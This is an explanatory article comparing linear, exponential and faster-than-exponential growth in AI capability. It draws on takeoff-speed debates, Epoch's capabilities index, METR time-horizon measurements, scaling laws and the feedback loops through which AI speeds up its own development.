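# Does compounding growth in AI capability lead to different kinds of outcomes than linear growth?

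## What do linear, exponential and explosive growth mean, and what is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do intellectual work, and building them is also intellectual work. A system that programs well or designs good experiments can help its makers build the next system, which may help more. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, whether humans still do nearly all of the work or none of it. If each round of improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker, AI progress compounds, like interest in a savings account. Otherwise, AI can still improve by roughly the same amount each year.

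Some people think compounding growth in AI capability would lead to outcomes that linear growth would not, such as mistakes that nobody has time to fix, or one company or country getting so far ahead that no other can check it. Others think the same things would happen either way, but at different times. People use the mathematical terms in this debate loosely, and "exponential" in particular often just means "fast".

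### The growth laws

One equation covers the main cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent p fixes how strongly present capability feeds into further gains. (Ord's own letter for it is r, which other authors need for something else.)

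With p = 0, capability has no effect on its own growth, so the absolute gain is the same in each period and growth is linear. With p between 0 and 1, the absolute gain rises each period but the percentage rate falls (p = ½ gives quadratic growth). With p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level already reached, so the percentage gain is the same in each period and the doubling time is constant. This is exponential growth. With p above 1, the percentage rate rises and doubling times shrink. This is faster-than-exponential growth, which is what "explosive" usually means when it is used precisely.

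Suppose that three AI programmes start at a capability of 1 and improve equally fast at first, by 0.2 per unit of time.

| Time t | Linear (p = 0): 1 + 0.2t | Exponential (p = 1): e^(0.2t) | Faster than exponential (p = 2): 1/(1 − 0.2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 50 |

After one unit of time, the top curve is only about 4 per cent above the bottom one, so someone with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which growth law applied. By t = 4 the p = 2 curve is clearly distinct, but the linear and exponential curves are still fairly close together. By t = 20 they are far apart, with the linear curve at 5 and the exponential at about 55.

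The growth laws are easier to tell apart by their doubling times than by their heights. The line takes 5 units of time to go from 1 to 2, 10 more to reach 4, and 20 more to reach 8. The exponential takes about 3.5 units to double from any height. The p = 2 curve takes 2.5 units to double, then 1.25, then about 0.6. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 5 units. The formula divides by zero at t = 5, a point called a finite-time singularity.

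Ord retells a toy model with the same arithmetic, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years in total, the computers are infinitely fast. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this. When an equation has a singularity, it must stop describing the world before that date, because some limit that it left out takes over. Every equation in this family with p above 1 eventually reaches a singularity (at t = 50 for p = 1.1 and the same starting pace), although Ord also finds forms of growth that are faster than any exponential and never reach infinity.

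A pure exponential has no special date at which growth takes off. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn sharply upward depends on how much of it is plotted, though people often treat it as a real event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, said in the early 2000s that many fields of technology were just reaching theirs. On a plot of e^(0.2t) that ends at t = 20, the curve passes half its final height at about t = 16.5. Extending the plot to t = 40 moves that point to about t = 36.5 and makes everything before t = 20 look flat. From any point on the curve, the past looks flat and the future steep, in the same proportions. So if AI capability follows a true exponential, compounding alone gives no reason to expect a change of character in one year rather than another. Such a change would have to come from either a rising percentage growth rate or a fixed threshold in the world that the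 curve happens to cross.

Real exponential growth also ends. The standard model of this is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. The subtracted term is negligible while A is small and cancels growth entirely when A reaches K, which produces an S-curve. With a ceiling of 100 and k still at 0.2, the S-curve is at 6.9 when t = 10, while the unlimited exponential is at 7.4. The values are 36 and 55 at t = 20, and 80 and 403 at t = 30. Data from only the first ten units of time would therefore give very little indication of where the ceiling is. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a period of linear progress may be exponential growth that is levelling off.

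None of this settles much about AI by itself. Kurzweil described long exponential trends in computing as a series of S-curves, in which each technology levels off and another takes over. Explosive growth, like exponential growth, can also be the early part of an S-curve. Ord observes that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, the explosive model may fit for only a short time but still cover a very large range of capabilities.

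### Where the debate came from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. In the passage that Ord quotes, Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". His argument establishes a feedback loop but not its strength. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2.

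Kurzweil also predicted acceleration, but he based his prediction on the long history of technology. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. In a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that people were mixing up three different views. The first, Kurzweil's, is that our intuitions about change are linear while technology speeds up, typically along smooth exponentials that let us predict when advances will arrive. The second, Good's, is that minds that improve minds would depart from those curves. The third, from the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that life after smarter-than-human minds would be different in kind, and that nobody can foresee it. The three views support one another in their mild forms but conflict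 in their strong forms, because nobody can use a trend line to date an event that breaks the trend.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to frame the matter as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting an improvement in itself. He sketched three scenarios. If returns shrink quickly, the result is a "fizzle", in which AI never becomes worth its cost for most skilled work and life goes on mostly as before. If returns just about sustain themselves, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, perhaps until output doubles every month to every year, and people have some chance to react. If returns are much larger, one system may get far ahead of everyone else. These scenarios differ in outcome as well as duration, which is the claim at issue. Yudkowsky warned that each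 scenario depends on many other assumptions, and that one can dispute whether the returns would lead to the outcome described.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI "takeoffs" by how long they take. A takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond us, and it is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he classifies them this way because the speed determines which responses are feasible. The guide also gives his formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. If the AI supplies that effort in proportion to its capability, growth is exponential when the difficulty stays constant. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to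 capability, the increases in effort and difficulty cancel and growth is linear.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic output instead of intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before the first year in which it doubles. "Slow" is misleading, because a doubling in four years already means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Even the p = 2 curve, with its doublings in four years, then two, then one, counts as slow although it is heading for a singularity. The definition rules out only a jump to a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling first. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examined estimates of world output since prehistory for jumps of the same relative size. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and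 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The data are thinnest for those periods, so this is weak evidence that jumps can happen and rather better evidence that they are rare.

### Capability and impact

Bostrom's definition and Christiano's measure different things, and both can accurately describe the same decade. Tom Davidson's slides for the talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish between them. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases.

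Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how far AI capability and its impact on the world can diverge. On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology (batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft) barely improves. Then centuries' worth of physical technology arrives in months, weeks or days. On the slower view, the feedback starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so its effects are visible in the outside world earlier. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but a transformed world much later. They may agree with more worried people about how fast capability will grow and disagree only about its impact.

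Davidson uses a compromise measure. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines takeoff as the period between AI being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and being able to automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the change within a year if they prioritised it. He prefers this measure to gross domestic product because bottlenecks might hold GDP down even as capabilities explode. Takeoff by this measure can also be alarming without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down.

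### The same date or the same capability

"Compounding leads to a different world" can mean two things. One is that AI capability differs at a given date. At t = 4 in the table, the linear programme is at 1.8 and the p = 2 programme is at 5, so the p = 2 world has much better AI, and may have more cures and worse weapons. But those are effects of capability, and the linear world also reaches 5, at t = 20. The other meaning is that reaching the same capability sooner changes the outcome, which a comparison at a fixed date does not show.

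Or one can fix the capability levels and compare how long people have between them. Suppose AI is a useful colleague at 4 and humans can no longer check its work at 8. Going from 4 to 8 takes 20 units of time in the linear world, about 3.5 in the exponential world and about 0.6 in the p = 2 world. Only this comparison isolates speed, because the machines at either end are the same in all three worlds.

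The time between two particular systems is also the same whatever scale is used to measure capability, whereas whether progress is linear can depend on the scale. Ord notes that computers' chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs improve exponentially if measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Davidson's best guess in his report was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of them. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone, but about 5 if the partly capable AI speeds up software, hardware and the economy along the way. The figures predate current systems, and he considered them uncertain. The comparison is still useful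 because both runs start and finish at the same capabilities, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from AI's feedback on its own development.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years. They concede that if every historical process ran ten times faster, the same history would just finish sooner. But they argue that human thought and learning, institutional schedules, and trial and error over a lifetime would not keep up with technology. Speeding up technology alone is like slowing all of these down, as if people lived through the real century awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Compressed tenfold, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision within a single day would have been "quite different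 and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the fast century would be worse overall, only that it would bring difficulties of its own.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because a linear world that reaches a given capability years later has also had years to change in other ways. Growth can also be fast without compounding, since a steep enough line goes from 4 to 8 faster than a shallow exponential does. Compounding makes the pace of the early steps a poor guide to the pace of the later ones. People in the p = 2 world had 2.5 units of time to get used to the first doubling and a quarter of that for the third, whereas in the linear world the third doubling takes four times as long as the first.

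### What would count as a difference in kind

If compounding growth only brings the same outcomes sooner, or more of them, it differs from linear growth in degree, however large the difference. Four things would make it a difference in kind, and each requires something besides fast growth.

One is that people can no longer correct a mistake in time. This depends on how long a correction takes and how long it is until the next step makes the correction useless. If noticing and repairing a fault takes one unit of time, then during the doubling from 4 to 8 people can do it twenty times in the linear world and three times in the exponential world, but they can't finish even once in the p = 2 world. Yudkowsky illustrates the same point within a single growth law, using Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction. In December 1942 the neutron level in the pile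 doubled every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. The level rose so slowly because uranium releases a small share of its neutrons late. If the pile had multiplied its neutrons by the same factor per generation without relying on the late ones, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth would still have been exponential, but the same fourteen doublings would have taken under a second and a half, too little time to push a control rod back in.

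Another change in kind is that a lead becomes dominance. Under linear growth, a six-month lead always amounts to the same gap in capability, but under faster growth that gap keeps widening. Cotra worries that a six-month lead in AI might become a lead of centuries in weapons. The lead becomes dominance when the leader can impose its will on everyone else, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

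Compounding might also carry AI to a level that it would otherwise never reach. For this to happen, something must stop linear growth below that level, because a straight line that keeps rising eventually passes every level. The obstacle could be a ceiling, a point at which improvements no longer return as much as was put into them (as in Yudkowsky's fizzle), or a war or a law.

The last is that nobody can reverse the result. Examples include human extinction and a regime that can entrench itself permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fast transition to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. But extinction would be as final under linear growth as under explosive growth, so an irreversible outcome counts as an effect of compounding only if a world with linear growth would probably have avoided it.

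## Is AI capability growing linearly or exponentially?

The answer depends on the scale. The two most widely used charts of general AI progress include many of the same models, but the best models lie near a straight line on one and rise exponentially on the other. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and neither really measures capability.

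### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Each one is useful only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If models A and B were both tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a newer one, Epoch can place A and C on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common.

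The method, item response theory, comes from the testing of people. Epoch assumes that each model's score on each benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50 per cent. A model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the scores at once instead of setting the difficulties by hand.

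The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Like Celsius, the scale has no true zero, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the differences between scores are meant to be meaningful, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The gaps between models also depend on assuming a logistic curve. The "no good y-axis" essay treats this choice as a fairly minor problem, since other reasonable curves give broadly the same results. Its larger concern is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If AI progress sped up while new benchmarks covered ever wider ranges of ability, the index might still rise in a straight line. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every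 benchmark has the same S-shape, shifted or stretched.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

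The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

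*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with more tasks, the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, but less than fourfold at the long-run rate. The 89-day estimate depends on the choice of tasks, since the older set gave 109 days for models since 2024.

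METR's January set has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

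The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also change if METR's strongest testers got the hardest tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

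Time horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the chart with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he inferred from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Inferring horizons from ECI scores adds error, but a gap of more than 30 times would remain even if that error were large. So the exponential describes tidy tasks with automatic scoring, and progress on messier work may follow a slower exponential or none.

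### One set of models, two shapes

When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose the best model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and gains ten points every year.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 160 | 16 hours |

The middle column grows linearly and the last grows exponentially, but both describe the same machines. METR's results can also look linear or exponential. *How to game the METR plot* shows that the exponential trend in horizons can be predicted from plain accuracy on HCAST, one of METR's main collections of tasks. In effect, METR's method converts a score into hours by raising a number to the power of that score.

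An extra hour of human work doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty for an AI, even though hours have the advantage of being real units with a real zero. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be bigger than all previous progress in AI, which hardly anyone believes.

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and re-estimated how the two are related using data from 26 AIs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

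The time-horizon scale can even produce a singularity, because an AI that matched human experts on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the trend to bend upward for a related reason. They think an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his post objected that a junior programmer can be good at multi-week tasks and still be far from ready to direct a project of several years.

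### What more computing power buys

Developers can also get steady progress out of rapidly growing inputs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word. With model size and data well matched, the loss L fell as a small power of the training compute C:

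L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Starting from a loss of 3, successive tenfold increases take it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. The steps are nearly equal, but each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) later added a minimum loss to the formula relating loss to compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The steps shrink as the loss approaches that minimum.

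If developers multiply compute by the same factor every year, the loss falls almost linearly. If they add the same amount of compute every year, each tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. Linear growth in capability can therefore depend on exponential growth in spending, chips or the efficiency of algorithms. Linear gains in capability also needn't bring linear benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

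### Sudden abilities

Some skills improve abruptly even though loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

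*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the jumps largely to the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability q^5. As q rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. On a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing.

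Later work found that some thresholds are real and that some of these can be predicted. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a particular level, even when partial credit was given. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained weaker models further on a given task and could in some cases predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, since a sum with four out of five digits correct is still wrong.

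### Has progress sped up?

If progress on the ECI had been linear, the score would have risen by the same number of points each year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether progress was linear on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an Epoch index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric, listed here from slowest to fastest growth.

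| Curve | On the ECI | On METR's horizon, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | Constant speed | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two exponentials |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data favour it | Exponential, with at most one change of doubling time |
| Log-augmented line | Speed rises, ever more slowly | Slightly faster than exponential |
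| Quadratic | Speed rises by equal amounts | Faster than exponential |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time above 1 | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | Speed rises by a constant percentage | Exponential of an exponential |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite on a finite date | Infinite on a finite date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit known data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main test was the errors over the following six months. Epoch ran the analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from three companies. The other two tracked the best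 available score day by day, and one of these did so in a way that kept frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

Three of the metrics gave strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, the best predictor was the reasoning split, which fits one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, those that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at that benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a speed-up.

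The study could not single out one growth law, because several upward-bending curves predicted any one metric about as well as the best curve did. Epoch checked this by dropping single models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and identifying which curves then beat the overall best in at least 5 per cent of the trials. With so few record-setting models and a test only six months ahead, a bent line and a hyperbola can make almost the same predictions over the test period, even though their forecasts for 2030 are very different.

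The best-fitting curve has two constant speeds with one switch between them, so it isn't compounding. We would expect this shape if companies found a better training method once. Around the same time, they began using much more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers) and letting models compute for longer before answering, so Epoch doesn't attribute the speedup to reasoning alone. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the three metrics that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. These metrics also aren't fully independent. The "no good y-axis" essay suggests that a shared quirk of measurement might explain the 2024 bend in both the ECI and the time horizon.

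Newer evidence has not settled whether growth is linear or exponential. Todd reported in the spring that outside estimates of the ECI of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were on trend, but that Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. A commenter pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

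### Dates instead of scales

People who disagree about the shape of progress can still bet on whether any model will be able to do a stated task at a stated reliability by the end of 2026, because the answer doesn't depend on how a chart's vertical axis is scaled. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and by early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

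The waits between such dates can also be compared, since they are the same on any scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, 23 months later, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours less than 12 months after that. The second wait was about half as long, although by Fithian's estimates the second step was harder, because most of the first step was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The second step would still be harder if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval.

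The choice of tasks can still affect whether progress appears to accelerate. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, the waits between tasks of one, two, four and eight hours are equal, but the waits between tasks of one, two, three and four hours get shorter. People therefore need to fix the list in advance, and to pick tasks because it would matter if models could do them, not because they are evenly spaced on a chart. METR's November tests included one such task, designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, so there is not yet a date when models became able to do that task.

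## Which AI capabilities feed further progress, and which do not?

An AI that could design good evaluations would help its makers build a better AI, while one that could make good coffee would help them only by earning money. Equations such as dA/dt = kA^p omit this difference because they represent capability as a single quantity, all of which contributes to further research.

Much apparent self-improvement also does not carry over to the next round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) sorts self-improving systems by what they change. When a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, only the draft improves. A gain carries over only if something reusable changes, such as the model's parameters, the tasks it trains on, or the tools, memory and workflow around it (called a harness). Some systems also change the procedure that proposes and tests these changes. If that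 procedure stays fixed, the system can produce better agents each round without getting better at improving them.

### The feedback loops

Software improvements feed back into AI progress fastest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define software as everything that improves AI apart from computing power, including training algorithms and synthetic data. A company can apply such an improvement to every chip it already owns, so the next round of research starts with more and better AI researchers. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for five years. Engineers can change a harness (the code that connects a model to its tools) in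 an afternoon, but experiments and training runs take longer, and the article forecasts that this loop will play out over months.

AI models are also helping to design chips. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running trained models. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time for that chip. The chipmaker AMD also used OpenAI's models on its next flagship processor. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the design improved by 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, and that a year's worth of development took under five months.

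A better chip makes computation cheaper for every model that runs on it, but only after the chip has been made and installed. Suppose design takes a year and everything afterwards takes another. Cutting design to five months would shorten the whole cycle from 24 months to 17, and even instant design would only shorten it to 12. The loop is slow, but its returns have been large. 80,000 Hours notes that between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold (about four doublings) while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold (about twenty doublings).

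Chip production has the longest delay, because a new plant takes years to build and equip. Each round produces more chips and more machines for making them, which feed the next round. AI closes this loop only if robots can do the construction and factory work. Davidson and colleagues think it would then be the most likely of the hardware and software loops to sustain acceleration by itself. 80,000 Hours estimates that converting the world's car factories could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. The delay can't be shorter than the time needed to build a complete set of solar panels, chip plants and robots. Nobody knows how short that could get, though a fruit fly copies its brain and body in about a week. A loop run by robots is still theoretical, and people will be building the chip plants for a while yet, because AI's time horizon is very short on physical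 tasks such as making coffee.

Almost any useful AI skill can feed further progress by earning money. If an AI translates contracts well, customers pay for it, and the company buys more chips to train the next model, even without a better algorithm. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate closer to threefold for revenue, with Anthropic as an outlier. It also notes that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the companies' spending. Companies can therefore buy chips before they have the revenue to justify them, which speeds up the feedback loop but leaves it vulnerable if sales disappoint.

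In the last loop, models generate their own training data. Liu and colleagues describe a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the reasoning that passes a filter. A later system, Absolute Zero, also invents the problems and runs code to check the answers. A round of this loop can be as short as a training run. But if finding the answer requires a real-world test, such as a drug trial, the round takes as long as the trial.

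Data and software may not be separate loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of early training text is probably a one-time gain, while companies could keep expanding the supply of later training material, with AI helping to design it.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capabilities into two kinds. Narrow capabilities, such as coding and the search for more efficient algorithms, help improve AI itself, while broad capabilities raise economic output. In their model, better algorithms improve both kinds, but only narrow capabilities help produce better algorithms. The model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore doesn't include broad capabilities. Progress in algorithms could keep accelerating while AI's legal advice improved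 at an ordinary pace.

The same algorithms could speed up progress in one group of skills and not the other, because each algorithmic gain may add less to broad skills than the one before. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If every doubling adds 20 per cent to broad capability, broad capability accelerates too. But if the doublings add 20, 10 and 5 per cent, broad capability grows by about 20 per cent a year throughout, although the algorithms are improving four times as fast by the end. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if ordinary scaling made AI better than humans at algorithm search, while a shortage of data held it back in practical work.

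They call the clean split between capabilities that feed further progress and those that do not a strong simplification. Algorithm search is easy to speed up partly because a computer can score the results, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. A "narrow" acceleration would therefore probably include a good deal of economically valuable work.

The split also assumes a fixed amount of compute. Once revenue can buy more chips, broad skills also feed further progress, though more slowly. How much they contribute depends on whether customers keep wanting more. 80,000 Hours draws a comparison with electric lights, which changed daily life without setting off a self-sustaining loop, because people with enough lights don't keep buying more.

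### Why a spurt can stall

Some parts of AI development will get more help from AI than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of progress that dies out. Their example has two necessary processes whose computing costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and each fraction is a cost. Suppose building a model of a given quality takes $50 million of pretraining (learning to predict text) and $50 million of practice on problems, and AI researchers keep making practice cheaper but find no way to make pretraining cheaper.

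| Efficiency of practice | Cost of pretraining | Cost of practice | Total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $50m | $50m | $100m | 1.00 |
| 2× | $50m | $25m | $75m | 1.33 |
| 4× | $50m | $12.5m | $62.5m | 1.60 |
| 8× | $50m | $6.3m | $56.3m | 1.78 |
| 16× | $50m | $3.1m | $53.1m | 1.88 |
| 1,000× | $50m | $0.05m | $50.05m | 2.00 |

The first doubling raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent and the fourth by only 6 per cent. The total cost never falls below $50 million, however cheap practice gets, so overall efficiency can at most double. The AI researchers improve only as overall efficiency improves, so their help levels off too.

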